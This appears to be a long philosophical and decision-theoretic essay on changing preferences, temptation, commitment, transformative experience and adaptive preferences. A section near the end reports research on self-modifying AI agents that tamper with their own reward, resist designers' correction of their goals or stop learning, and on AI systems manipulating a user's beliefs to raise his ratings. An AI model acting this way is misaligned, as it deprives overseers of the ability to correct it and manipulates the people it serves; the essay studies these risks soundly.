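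Their answers don't fit very well with the view that preferences stay constant and resisting temptation takes effort. Someone who refuses treatment during a manic episode usually disagrees with the directive, rather than feeling an urge she would be glad to lose. The case for overriding her rests on the claim that her judgement is impaired and will recover. In dementia it won't recover, so it is much harder to settle how much authority her earlier values should have.

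### The case for being resolute

The app would give the man with the phone his five minutes, but he would have to pay for the app. His favourite result is to have the five minutes for free, and for that he must be a resolute planner, who logs on and then logs off at 1:05 even though he would then rather stay.

Edward McClennen argued in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) that a resolute planner can do better than a sophisticated one by his own standards. Thoma's *Advice for the Steady* (2017) applies this argument to temptation. The sophisticated planner stays off altogether, while the resolute one gets his five minutes. According to the table, at 1:00, at 1:31 and even at 1:05, when he is tempted, the man prefers five minutes to staying off. So all his selves gain from the resolution, just as two people can both gain from a deal.

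David Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) starts from David Hume's story of two farmers. The first farmer's crop ripens earlier. Each would gain if they harvested both fields together, but once the first has his crop in, he will do better to stay at home than to help the second. The second foresees this and doesn't help him, so both harvest alone and end up worse off than if the first could be trusted to return the favour. Gauthier concludes that one should judge a way of deliberating by how well it serves a person's aims, and then judge each act by whether that way of deliberating calls for it.

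He recommends asking, when the time comes to act, whether keeping one's word will leave one better off than never having given it. If so, one should keep it. The first farmer passes this test, since helping in return for help is better than harvesting alone. The man at 1:05 also passes, since five minutes online is better than none.

Michael Bratman gives a different reason to keep to a plan in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). He argues that an intention, unlike even a strong desire, settles the question of what to do. Someone who intends to fly to Boston on Friday stops asking whether to go and works out how to get to the airport, and other people can arrange to meet her. She would lose most of this benefit if she reopened the question every hour, so it is rational for her to have habits that govern when she reconsiders. Bratman judges these habits by how well they help her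 get what she wants in the long run.

Richard Holton extends this to temptation in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009). He defines a resolution as an intention formed to withstand desires that one expects to have later. He observes that temptation often changes people's judgement as well as their desires. A dieter looking at a cake may sincerely come to believe that one slice would do no harm. If she reconsiders her resolution, she will probably decide to eat the cake. But if she has a habit of not reconsidering, she can keep her resolution without acting against her judgement, because she hasn't formed a new one. Holton's account is the most realistic of the four because it describes something people actually do, but it gives less help to a dieter who has already reconsidered and concluded that she should eat the cake.

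### Acting on a plan one no longer prefers

Critics of resolute choice pose a dilemma. If at 1:05 the man prefers, all things considered, to stay online, it seems irrational for him to log off merely because he once decided to. If he doesn't, perhaps because he cares about keeping his resolutions, then he is doing what he prefers by logging off, and the preferences in the table are wrong.

Gauthier and McClennen accept the first description and deny that logging off is irrational, because a person who can log off does better overall. One reply is that a disposition may be useful without making every act it produces rational. A disposition to flee from snakes at once may be useful, even though it isn't sensible to flee from a plastic one.

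Thoma's more fundamental objection is that the resolute person does better only by some of his preferences. The first farmer ranks the possible outcomes the same way throughout, so being reliable leaves him better off by a fixed standard. The man with the phone has no such standard. At 1:05 he agrees that Gauthier's way of deliberating is better than staying off, but he would prefer one that had let him log on and then stay for thirty minutes.

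Gauthier later suggested that a tempted person usually still wants to resist similar temptations in future, and could act on that preference now. Thoma replies that, given what the person currently wants, it would be even better to give in this once and resist every other time. She is right if giving in once has no further consequences. But if one lapse makes the next more likely, as the dieter with two consistent plans expected, the person has an ordinary reason to resist now and doesn't need a theory of resolve.

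McClennen's comparison with a deal between selves has a similar problem. If the selves are separate agents, the one at 1:05 never agreed to anything. He is like a farmer who comes back from a break to find that a neighbour has harvested the rest of his field unasked. The farmer may be grateful, but he has made no bargain. If the selves are one agent who has changed his mind, his new preference would normally replace the old one. Nobody would insist on helping a neighbour with his harvest after the neighbour had decided he would rather work alone.

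The theory also gives odd results when a person's earlier and later selves can't both gain from a deal. Thoma imagines knowing that at four o'clock she will be tempted by a pastry, whatever she does beforehand. Resisting doesn't spare any of her selves the trouble of avoiding the temptation, and the four o'clock self loses a pastry, so McClennen's argument doesn't support resisting. It would be strange if people had reason to resist only the temptations they could have taken trouble to avoid.

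Thoma's own view is that preferences between particular outcomes are often a poor summary of what a person more basically desires. The man may want to get his afternoon's work done just as much at 1:05 as at 1:00, but lose sight of this while a video is playing. If so, he should log off because doing so serves what he wants now, and his earlier decision matters only as a reminder. Thoma thus takes the second side of the dilemma and accepts that the table was misleading. However, her view gives no reason to resist to someone whose basic desires really have changed.

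Thoma allows one case in between. Sometimes a person's desires don't settle how to rank two options, and either ranking would be a fair summary of them. A man may care about both rest and work without having an exact rate at which he would trade one for the other. He could then stick to one ranking all afternoon without acting against any of his desires, and he would avoid the losses that come from switching. Here his earlier plan settles a ranking that his desires alone leave open, though Thoma thinks only some real temptations are like this.

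Her objection seems to me unanswerable when a resolute planner's wants have completely changed. It is weaker against Bratman and Holton, who mainly explain how people with fairly stable aims manage to pursue them.

### Brief temptations and lasting changes

Resolve is easier to defend when the change in preferences is brief. By 1:31 the man will again wish that he had spent only five minutes online, so his preference for thirty minutes conflicts with both his earlier and his later preferences. In a later essay, *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1998), Bratman proposed that it can be rational to keep to a plan against a present preference if one would later be glad to have kept to it and would regret having given it up. The man can recognise this reason at 1:05, provided that he cares then about how he will see the matter later. Thoma would add that caring about this is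 optional, since the idea of pursuing one's ends does not require giving weight to ends held at other times.

After a lasting change, there is no such return. Fernando could resolve now to give money to charity each month once he has retired. But if his later preference for giving to his children lasts for the rest of his life, he will never regret having dropped the resolution. Gauthier's test also permits him to drop it, because by his preferences in retirement, he would be better off if he had never made the resolution and had given the money to his children. McClennen cannot find a gain for both selves either, since every pound that goes to charity is a loss to the older Fernando.

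Pettigrew objects that resolute choice would bind people to whatever they happened to want first. As soon as someone could form a plan for her whole life, she would choose the one that best suited her preferences at the time, and would then have to follow it for good. She could acquire new values but never act on them. He asks why "the dead hand of the past" should have so much control. The objection is much weaker in the phone case, where the earlier preferences are only five minutes old and about to return.

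However, how long a change lasts is only a rough guide to whether someone should keep an earlier resolution. It matters more whether the person, when thinking clearly, rejects the new preference or accepts it as their own. An addict's craving may last for decades, and he may wish throughout that he didn't have it. He then has good reason to keep an old resolution to stop, because it expresses something he still wants. But a week spent nursing a sick friend might show someone that she had been wrong about her career, even if the feeling fades once she returns to work.

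A commitment device doesn't depend on that acceptance. If Fernando irrevocably signs away 10% of his pension to charity today, the money will go there whether or not he later sees any reason to give it. Signing secures the donation, which his resolve probably couldn't, but it does so by taking the decision away from the older Fernando, who will have to live on the rest.

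## Planning when later preferences are unknown

Most people planning for retirement don't know what they will want by then, which gives them a reason to leave their decisions open. Witsenhausen (1974), in *On The Uncertainty of Future Preferences*, suggests that long-range planners usually treat their present preferences as permanent. He notes that Americans gave the environment more weight in judging energy policy in 1973 than in 1953. Planners in 1953 couldn't have known how much opinion would change, but he thinks they should have allowed for some change. A planner who allows for change may choose a plan that is slightly worse by her present preferences but easier to adjust.

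### What it is worth to choose later

A woman is booking next summer's holiday. By then she will be in the mood for either the sea or the mountains, and she thinks each is equally likely. In the first mood, the sea is worth 10 to her and the mountains 2. In the second, these values are reversed. If she commits to either holiday now, its expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. If she can keep both options open until she leaves, she gets 10 in either mood, so being able to choose later is worth 4.

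Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, worked out when a person's choices fit this kind of calculation. He looked at how people rank menus, as Gul and Pesendorfer later did for temptation. His formula for the value of a menu is

V(menu) = Σ max U(b, s)

Here s is a possible later taste and b is an item on the menu. For each taste, one finds the item on the menu with the highest U, then adds up these values. U already includes the probability of the taste, so in the first mood the sea counts as 0.5 × 10 = 5. The table adds a third holiday, a lake, worth 7 to the woman in either mood.

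| Menu | If she wants the sea | If she wants the mountains | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Mountains | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Lake | 3.5 | 3.5 | 7 |
| Sea and mountains | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| All three | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The lake is the best choice if she can make only one booking, but it adds nothing once she has the other two, because whatever her later taste, one of them will suit her better. To decide which options to keep open, she needs to know which ones would be best under some later taste.

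Kreps's formula fits any complete and transitive ranking of menus that meets two conditions. A menu must be at least as good as any shorter menu it contains, and an item that doesn't improve a menu must not improve a longer version of that menu. Kreps derived the list of later tastes from the ranking instead of assuming it. A woman who values a menu of two holidays above either holiday alone must be unsure which she will want. Gul and Pesendorfer rule this pattern out for Strotz's planner, who predicts his later choice exactly.

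Being able to choose later is worth less to someone who is nearly sure what she will want. If the woman is 90% sure she will want the sea, booking the sea is worth 9.2, and keeping both options open adds only 0.8.

The pension saver, who has a 0.7 chance of coming to prefer the income, can use the same method. If the fund let her choose at 70, her expected utility would be 0.7 × 7.0 + 0.3 × 6.4 = 6.82, compared with 6.52 for the better of the two plans. Multiplying her utilities at 30 by ten reversed the order of the plans, but choosing at 70 would still come first on that or any other scale, because she gets the better plan by whichever taste she turns out to have. So if choosing later costs nothing, and she is content for her later taste to decide, she doesn't have to compare the two scales. If the fund charges for the choice, she has to compare them again, to weigh the fee under one taste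 against the gain under the other.

### What a ranking of menus reveals

Different lists of later tastes can produce the same ranking of menus. Suppose someone choosing among the sea, the mountains and a city always prefers a longer menu to a shorter one and is indifferent between menus of the same length. At least two different lists, each with three possible tastes, fit her choices.

| | Sea | Mountains | City |
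|---|---|---|---|
| First list, taste 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| First list, taste 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| First list, taste 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Second list, taste 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Second list, taste 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Second list, taste 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Menus of one, two and three holidays are worth 4, 5 and 6 on the first list, and 6, 8 and 9 on the second. Both lists rank the menus in the same order, so her choices can't show which list is right.

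*Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) solved this problem by letting menus contain lotteries. Suppose her menu offers the sea or a coin toss between the mountains and the city, and a travel agent adds a coin toss between the sea and the mountains. On the first list, the menu's value stays at 5. On the second list, it rises from 7.5 to 8, because a person with taste 2 would like the new coin toss best. Dekel and colleagues prove that enough choices of this kind identify the possible later tastes, if each taste follows the expected utility rule. Their main condition is that a person doesn't care whether she is also allowed to choose between the items on her menu at random.

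They also dropped Kreps's assumption that a longer menu is never worse. In their more general formula, a person values a menu by adding the value of its best item under some tastes and subtracting it under others. She wants flexibility for the first group of tastes and commitment for the second. Gul and Pesendorfer's formula for temptation is a simple case, with one taste that counts positively and one negatively. In a 2007 corrigendum, Dekel, Lipman and colleagues showed that two of the original paper's three formulas need stronger conditions than it stated.

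Dekel and colleagues were mainly interested in people who know that they haven't thought of everything. A woman may be unable to list the events that could change her mind about a holiday, such as a new friend or a bad knee. But if her ranking of menus is orderly enough, she acts as if she had a list of the ways she might later feel and a weight for each. Dekel and colleagues leave open whether she has such a list.

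Even with lotteries, choices between menus don't reveal how likely each taste is. One traveller might want the sea with probability 0.5 and value it at 10 when she does. Another might want it with probability 0.25 and value it at 20. In both cases the sea contributes 5 in expected value, so the two travellers can rank all menus in the same way. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, tries to separate beliefs from tastes by also using how a person's choice of menu depends on information she receives. Data on how often similar people later choose the sea would also help separate them.

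This gap matters more to an economist than to the traveller, who may know roughly how likely each mood is. But she can't rank the menus until she has decided how much satisfying one later taste should count against satisfying another, and Kreps's formula describes someone who has already made that decision.

### Changes one accepts and changes one rejects

The woman booking a holiday is happy to follow whichever mood she ends up in. People are often less willing to follow a change in their values. In a 2014 blog post, *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II*, Pettigrew imagines someone who expects to drift from liberal to illiberal opinions on immigration over the next 20 years, and who can choose today the policy that will apply then. He thinks this person should choose the liberal policy, because they regard the later opinion as mistaken. But for a trip to a water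 park, a case much like Erik's, he thinks the person should follow their later taste, since neither taste is a mistake.

Someone who doesn't know which kind of change to expect has to weigh flexibility against commitment. Suppose a woman of 40 wants to help refugees when she is 60. If she locks her money into a particular charity now, the result is worth 6 to her. If she keeps the money free, she may learn more and find a use for it that she would now agree is better, worth 10. Or she may stop caring about refugees and spend it on something she now considers worthless. If p is the probability of the first outcome, keeping the money free has an expected value of 10p, so she should keep it free only if p is above 0.6.

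She could also choose something between a complete lock and complete freedom, such as a trust that must spend the money on refugees but lets her pick the charity at 60. Say this is worth 9 if she changes in the way she accepts and 5 if she doesn't, since she may then choose carelessly. When p is 0.6, the trust is worth 7.4 and the other two arrangements are each worth 6. The trust is the best of the three whenever p is between 0.25 and about 0.83.

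The probability p is harder to estimate than the probability of a mood, because whether a change is acceptable can depend on how it comes about. She might turn against her charity after reading evidence that she would find convincing today, or after years of listening to a bitter colleague, and a trust deed cannot easily distinguish between the two.

### How much saving to lock in

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, studied which options a saver should leave herself when she expects both good and bad reasons to spend. Suppose a woman will have 110 to divide between two years. Her utility is θ ln c + ln k, where c is what she spends in the first year and k is what she leaves for the second. θ measures how much she needs money in the first year, and is equally likely to be anything from 0.5 to 1.5, since she may fall ill or her roof may leak. She will know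 θ once the first year begins, but present bias will then make her maximise θ ln c + 0.75 ln k instead.

Beforehand, she wants her later self to spend more when θ is high, but not to spend more because of the bias. If a bank could observe θ, she could have it release the right amount. But only her later self will know θ, and she can always claim a great need in order to spend more. All she can do in advance is remove some options and let her later self choose from the rest.

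With these numbers, the best arrangement is to require a saving of at least 50 and leave her free otherwise.

| Need this year (θ) | Spending she would want in advance | Spending if she is free | Spending if she must save 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36.7 | 44.0 | 44.0 |
| 0.9 | 52.1 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| 1.2 | 60.0 | 67.7 | 60.0 |
| 1.5 | 66.0 | 73.3 | 60.0 |

The rule doesn't prevent overspending when her need is small, and when her need is greatest, it makes her spend less than she would have wanted in advance. These errors balance out because the rule binds when θ is above 0.9, the average θ in those cases is 1.2, and 60 is exactly what she would have wanted in advance to spend at 1.2.

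She should set a minimum level of saving. Even at the greatest possible need, she would want to spend only 66, so a wish to spend more must come partly from the bias, and she loses nothing by ruling it out. Amador and colleagues show that she should limit spending to somewhat less than 66, because just below 66 most of the extra spending still comes from the bias.

The stronger the bias, the higher the minimum should be. With a β of 0.938, the average for money, the minimum should be only 45.6, and it would make her save more than she otherwise would in fewer than one case in five. With a β of 0.5, she should commit to saving 55 whatever happens.

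A minimum alone is the best arrangement if F(θ) + (1 − β)θf(θ) never falls as θ rises towards the point where the minimum binds. Here F(θ) is the probability that her need is no greater than θ, and f(θ) is the probability density at θ. Roughly, greater needs must not become rare too quickly. With a β of 0.75, the density may fall by up to about 5% for each 1% rise in need. If the density falls faster, she can do better by also forbidding a middle range of spending. When she would have chosen an amount in that range, she must instead choose one end of it. Since lower needs are much more common, she will move down more often than up.

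She might also use penalties that destroy money, such as a fee for heavy spending. Amador and colleagues claimed that she never has to use such penalties if her need can take only two values. Ambrus and Egorov (2013), in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, showed that this is wrong and that the general result on minimum saving also needs correcting. The case for a plain minimum is therefore most secure when needs are spread out in the way just described.

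When a minimum is enough, it is easy to arrange. She can put 50 in an account that is locked until next year and keep the rest available, and no one has to monitor her. Such an account can also allow early withdrawals for needs that an outsider can check, as the Philippine bank did for medical emergencies.

The calculation assumes that she knows how strong her bias is and how much her needs vary, but many savers in John's trial seem to have misjudged their bias. In a version of the model with more periods, Amador and colleagues also assume that a bad year doesn't make another one more likely. Halac and Yared study the same trade-off when shocks persist, for a present-biased government setting its own fiscal rule. Persistence also matters for households, since someone who loses her job this year may still need extra money next year.

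### Experiences that nobody can imagine beforehand

Keeping two holidays open is useful to someone who will find out which one she wants before she has to choose. But someone deciding whether to have a first child may find out how much she values being a parent only after becoming one. Although she can keep the option open by waiting, she won't learn what she most needs to know that way.

L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that decisions like this defeat the usual way of choosing. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches something that a person could not learn without it, such as what durian fruit tastes like. It is personally transformative if it changes her core preferences. Paul calls an experience transformative if it does both. Her examples include having a first child and, more fancifully, becoming a vampire. Her argument goes roughly as follows:

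1. To make a major decision authentically, a person imagines living through each outcome and judges how much that life would be worth to her. Paul calls this cognitive modelling.
2. A person who has never been a parent can't imagine what it would be like for her. Nor can she tell how she would value it once her core preferences had changed.
3. So she can't assign a utility to having a child.
4. Without that utility she can't calculate an expected utility, so she can't make the decision rationally in this way.

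She could try to decide on other grounds, such as money or duty. Paul replies that the unknown experience might be so good or so bad that it outweighs everything else.

Pettigrew points out in *Transformative experience and decision theory* that Paul's argument doesn't affect every kind of decision theory. Many theorists think that utilities merely summarise a person's existing preferences, and that rationality only requires those preferences to be orderly. A woman can have orderly preferences about parenthood without being able to imagine it. Paul's argument does apply to people who use their utilities to decide what to do or to justify what they did.

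Paul proposes that people decide whether to have children by what she calls revelatory value, which is how much they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become. Someone offered durian for the first time can't compare its taste with that of a mango, but they can ask whether they want to find out what it tastes like. A prospective parent can ask the same question about parenthood.

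Some people do decide this way, but it has problems as a general rule. Krister Bykvist and Orri Stefánsson objected in 2017 that a wish to discover something doesn't seem to depend on what the experience is like, and Paul had set aside values of that kind when she stated the problem. Her proposal also fits badly with her idea of an authentic choice, which is supposed to require imagining the outcomes. A person who decides by revelatory value doesn't have to imagine them. Finally, curiosity is a poor guide to risk. Someone who had never taken heroin might be very curious about what it is like, but she would be unwise to ignore how badly it might end.

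### Probabilities over one's own utilities

Pettigrew's solution is to treat one's own utilities as something else to be uncertain about. He has never eaten Vegemite, and he imagines a bet in which he wins a slice of Vegemite toast if a coin lands heads and loses £1 if it lands tails. He knows the toast would have some utility for him, though not how much, and he can assign probabilities to the possible values without knowing what Vegemite tastes like.

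A person deciding whether to have children can get evidence about her later preferences from parents similar to her. If 40% of them assign having children a utility of 2 and 60% assign it 4, her expected utility for having children is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.2. She should have a child if a childless life has a utility of 3 for her, but not if it has a utility of 3.5.

Paul objects that a person who decides like this isn't choosing authentically, because she relies on facts about other people instead of her own point of view. Paul compares this to following a moral code or the customs of a group that one doesn't identify with. Pettigrew answers that he would use the survey to learn about himself. Suppose he thinks there is a 70% chance that he would value parenthood highly, because 70% of the parents in a survey do. If he then learned that these parents differed from him in everything else they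 valued, he would stop relying on the survey. Someone just deferring to the majority would have no reason to do that.

This seems to answer the worry about authenticity. It is harder to answer Paul's complaint that statistics are too coarse to predict how a particular person would experience parenthood. An expected utility can depend heavily on rare outcomes, and surveys provide the least information about those. If there is also a 1 in 100 chance that having a child would be worth −100, the expected utility of having a child drops from 3.2 to about 2.2, which reverses the decision for someone whose childless life is worth 3.

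The utilities also have to be on the same scale. Yoaav Isaacs argued in 2020 that Pettigrew can't average the utilities of different people, because multiplying someone's utilities by a positive number or adding a constant to them leaves the preferences they represent unchanged. If the second group of parents had used units half the size, their 4 would have been an 8, and the average would have been 5.6 instead of 3.2. Someone who assigns 4 to a childless life should stay childless if the average is 3.2 but have a child if it is 5.6, even though no parent's preferences have changed.

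Witsenhausen mentions a partial remedy. Utilities on two scales aren't comparable, but ratios between differences in utility are. Suppose someone who has tasted Vegemite on toast finds it as good as a gamble with a 40% chance of toast with jam and a 60% chance of plain toast. Vegemite then lies 40% of the way from plain toast to jam, whatever scale this person's utilities are on. Someone who hasn't tasted Vegemite can apply that figure to her own utilities for plain toast and jam, if her tastes are similar.

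The remedy works for Vegemite because eating it doesn't change how much anyone likes jam. But becoming a parent may change how much a person values the things they compare it with. Suppose a mother reports that having her child improved her life twice as much as a promotion would. She may care a great deal about the child, or she may have stopped caring about promotions, and either would produce the same ratio. Pettigrew's method therefore works better for new experiences than for new core preferences. He treats new core preferences separately, by averaging over a person's past, present and future selves.

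### Learning from other people's reports

In 2015, Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa questioned whether a person has to imagine an experience. They distinguish what an experience is like from how good or bad it is. Someone who has never had a kidney stone doesn't know what the pain is like, but she knows from other people's descriptions and behaviour that she should avoid it. She can also infer something about it from other pains she has had. The women who predicted their enjoyment of a speed date from another woman's report also relied on someone else's experience.

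Paul replies that a person doesn't know which of her friends to learn from, since nobody has shown which similarities between people matter for how they take to parenthood. The reply is reasonable, but it shows only that the person should be less confident in what she learns. For the same reason, she should give less weight to a friend's advice about a new city or career, yet few people would ignore that advice.

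Different kinds of report can also favor different choices. Paul notes that studies tend to find parents less happy than comparable people without children, so a person who relied on those figures alone would stay childless. Yet a 2016 report by Holger Geißler and Anke Laude found that only about one parent in five regretted having children. Many parents may want things besides happiness, and others may now judge the decision by preferences they acquired as parents. In the second case, the lack of regret shows that a new parent will probably be glad of her choice, but not that it was the better choice by the preferences she had when she made it.

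### Deciding without knowing what it will be like

Kevin Reuter and Michael Messerli proposed in 2018 that a person can sometimes decide even if she has no idea what an experience will be like. She lists the things that matter to her, gives each a weight, and scores how strongly each favours each option, from 0 to 1. In one example, the experience of being a parent has a weight of 0.25 and an unknown score.

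| Consideration | Weight | Score for having a child | Score against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's wishes | 0.40 | 1 | 0 |
| Finances | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| What being a parent is like | 0.25 | unknown | unknown |

The known considerations total 0.575 for having a child and 0.175 against. Even if the experience of being a parent counted entirely against it, the total against would rise only to 0.425. She should therefore have the child, whatever that experience turns out to be like.

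The method settles a decision only if the known considerations favour one option by more than the weight of the unknown consideration. Here the lead is 0.4 and the unknown consideration's weight is 0.25. If her partner's wishes had a weight of 0.2, her finances 0.4 and the experience 0.4, the lead would be 0.2, and the unknown score could determine the decision.

Reuter and Messerli asked people how much weight they gave to various considerations in deciding whether to have a child. Most gave the experience of being a parent too little weight for it to prevent a decision. Parents and people without children gave similar weights, which suggests that becoming a parent doesn't much change them. Following the same people before and after a birth would give stronger evidence, because those who chose to have children may have weighed things differently from the start.

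Vladimir Chituc, Paul and Molly Crockett replied in 2021 that people tend to give less weight to whatever they can't evaluate. If so, people may give the experience little weight because of the ignorance that worries Paul. This is plausible, but it doesn't show how much weight the experience should get.

The limits on the scores are a more serious difficulty. Paul worries that the unknown experience could outweigh everything else, and capping scores at 1 rules this out by assumption. If the experience could score 3 against having a child, the total against would be 0.175 + 0.75 = 0.925, well above 0.575. Limits make the method easier to use, and they are harmless when nothing extreme is at stake. But if someone fears that parenthood could ruin her life, choosing a scale from 0 to 1 gives her no reason to think it won't.

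### Forecasting errors for transformative and ordinary events

Mathony and Messerli (2022), in *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*, tested Paul's claim that transformative experiences are especially hard to imagine. If she is right, they reason, people should be worse at predicting how happy they will be after a transformative event than after an ordinary one. They gathered earlier studies in which one group predicted how happy they would be after an event and another group reported how happy they were after it. They sorted the studies by whether the event was transformative, such as a serious illness like HIV, or ordinary, such as a football match.

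Mathony and Messerli found that people's predictions were inaccurate for both kinds of event, with no systematic difference between the two. They conclude that being transformative isn't what makes an experience hard to imagine.

The result counts against a simple version of Paul's view, on which people can imagine ordinary outcomes well and transformative ones hardly at all. But it isn't very reassuring to someone making a decision, because equally large errors matter more when the decision can't be undone. Mathony and Messerli also have to treat happiness ratings as a measure of what Paul calls subjective value. To keep the two as close as possible, they included only studies of happiness and left out those of particular feelings. Paul, however, thinks an experience can be valuable for what it reveals even if it makes a person less happy.

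People might also predict their happiness correctly without imagining anything. A man could guess that he will rate his life 7 out of 10 as a father because his friends with children seem to be about that happy. If he is right, that wouldn't be evidence that he can imagine fatherhood, though it would support the view that he doesn't need to.

Comparing group averages can also hide large errors by individuals. Suppose everyone expects to rate their life 7 after having a child, and half later rate it 9 and half 5. The average forecast is exactly right, even though each person's forecast is wrong by 2 points. If forecasts about ordinary events have the same average error but smaller individual errors, comparing averages won't show the difference. A prospective parent could therefore be no more biased than a football fan but much less certain about how her own life will turn out.

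## Choices that change the chooser's own preferences

The pension saver expects her tastes to change whichever plan she picks, but a prospective parent's preferences may change because she has a child. Suppose she now values a childless life at 6 and parenthood at 4, but after having a child would value them at 3 and 8. She will approve of her choice either way, so knowing this doesn't help her choose.

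### Three rules for an agent that can change itself

Some of the clearest work on this problem concerns artificial agents, which might one day rewrite their own goals. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares three rules for scoring such a change. A hedonistic agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will hold then. An ignorant agent scores the future by its present utility function and overlooks how the change will alter its behaviour. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts how it will behave after the change.

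Suppose an agent will achieve an outcome worth 6 by its present utility function if it stays as it is. A pill would make it value idleness at 10, so it would then do nothing, which is worth 0 by its present function.

| Agent | Score for taking the pill | Score for refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 10 | 6 | Takes the pill |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 0 | 6 | Refuses |

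The ignorant agent gives the pill a 6 because it expects to go on working as before. This is much like the naive planner's mistake, and the agent would take the pill if someone offered it a penny. The realistic agent is more like the sophisticated planner.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chess program that is rewarded for winning and can enter a command that sets its utility to the maximum whatever happens on the board. A hedonistic program judges future outcomes by the utility function it will have then, so it enters the command, and Everitt and colleagues prove that no other choice scores higher by that standard. If utility is at most 1 at each step and each step counts for 0.9 of the one before, the program's total is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, the highest possible. A realistic program judges future outcomes by its current utility function, which rewards winning. It doesn't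 enter the command, because afterwards it would have no reason to win.

The hedonistic rule also has the problem of scale that the saver faced, because the 10 and the 6 come from different utility functions. Everitt and colleagues assume a common scale for their agents by limiting all utility functions to the range from 0 to 1.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that plans optimally will make only harmless changes to itself, such as rewriting its code to run faster. They admit that its good performance is "nearly tautological", because they measure performance by the agent's initial utility function. The proof therefore shows how an agent can preserve a goal, but doesn't show whether the goal is worth preserving. If the designers gave the agent the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to correct the function. If they meant it to learn its goals gradually,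 it may try to stop learning.

In *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem*, Wei Dai describes a similar example, a machine that tries to satisfy the preferences of everyone alive at the moment it decides. Births and deaths will keep changing its utility function, so the machine can best satisfy its current function by permanently limiting the list to people alive now. The preferences of those who happened to be alive that day would then shape the whole future.

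The proof about realistic agents also assumes that the rest of the world doesn't react to what the agent wants, but other people often do. Suppose a farming commune accepts only people who sincerely love the work, and its members are good at spotting pretence. A lonely man values life in the commune at 8 and his present life at 6, because he wants company. If a summer on a farm would make him love farming, the realistic rule recommends that he spend it there. So the rule allows a change in preferences when the change serves the preferences he already has.

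### When someone else can change a person's preferences

The same problem arises for an agent that acts on behalf of someone whose preferences it can change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model a person whose scores for an AI system's actions depend on a "cognitive state" that those actions may alter. In their main example, the system can show Bob conspiracy theories. The first one scores −100 by his original preferences, but it turns him into a believer who gives each later one +100. A system that maximises the total of the scores Bob gives at each moment will convert him if it has at least three rounds. A system that always uses his initial preferences will leave him alone if he starts out sceptical, but if he starts out as a believer, it will keep him one and win him back if he begins to doubt.

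Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find a flaw in each. The most cautious one rules out any policy that is worse than doing nothing by any set of preferences the person could come to have. In Bob's case, that leaves only doing nothing. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes regulating how AI systems influence preferences over time, so that people's values stay coherent and people would endorse them on reflection. This allows helpful influence, such as teaching. But Bob the believer may reflect on his new views and endorse them, so someone still has to decide whose reflection counts.

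### Sour grapes and character planning

People also change their own preferences, often without noticing. In *Sour grapes* (1983, reissued in 2016), Jon Elster discusses the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and so decides they are sour. Elster calls the fox's new preference adaptive, because it adjusts to what the fox can get. Adaptive preferences are awkward for any theory that judges people's well-being by whether they get what they want. By that measure, the fox loses nothing if someone fences off the vine, even though he dislikes the grapes only because he was already sure he couldn't have them.

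Elster contrasts sour grapes with character planning, in which a person recognises that an option is closed and deliberately develops a taste for something else. A woman who fails to get into medical school may persuade herself that medicine is dull, or she may still think it a fine career and set about learning to love teaching. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, notes that in Elster's account sour grapes usually makes the unavailable option look worse, while character planning usually makes an available option look better. He also notes that sour grapes tends to change preferences more than it needs to.

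It is harder to say why sour grapes is worse than character planning. Character planning is conscious and sour grapes isn't, but people form most preferences unconsciously, including the desire for sleep at the end of the day, and nobody thinks these are suspect. Another suggested difference is that in character planning, a person's preferences about her own preferences guide the change. Colburn answers this with an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman brought up to obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes, but wishes she did. If her wish suppresses her reluctance, she hardly becomes more independent.

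Colburn's own answer is that sour grapes works only while the person is unaware of its cause. The fox couldn't go on believing the grapes were sour if he admitted that he believed it because he couldn't reach them. The teacher can admit that she took up teaching because medical schools rejected her, and still love it. Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, instead distinguishes the two by their results, arguing that only character planning leaves a person with coherent preferences. The fox, for example, presumably still likes ripe grapes in general and has no evidence that these are different.

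Colburn's test seems more useful for someone planning a change, since she can ask beforehand whether she would keep her new preference if she knew where it came from. But the test doesn't show whether the change is a good idea. Suppose that losing interest in medicine would bring the woman peace of mind worth 2, and that a place at medical school would be worth 10, but she would refuse it once she had lost interest. If there is a 1 in 10 chance of a place coming up later, she loses 1 on average by refusing, so the change is worth making. If the chance is 3 in 10, she loses 3 on average, and she would do better to stay disappointed for a while. If she learns to like teaching instead, she avoids this loss as long as she doesn't come to like it more than medicine, because she would still accept a place.

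### Aspiring to a value one does not yet grasp

The woman who takes up teaching may know roughly what she hopes to get from it, but the philosopher Agnes Callard is interested in people who don't. In *Aspiration* (2018), she describes a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to value classical music. She finds symphonies dull now but suspects she is missing something. Callard calls her an aspirant, a person trying to acquire a value she can't yet fully appreciate. A student who takes the same class to impress rich clients is merely ambitious, because he already understands everything he wants from it.

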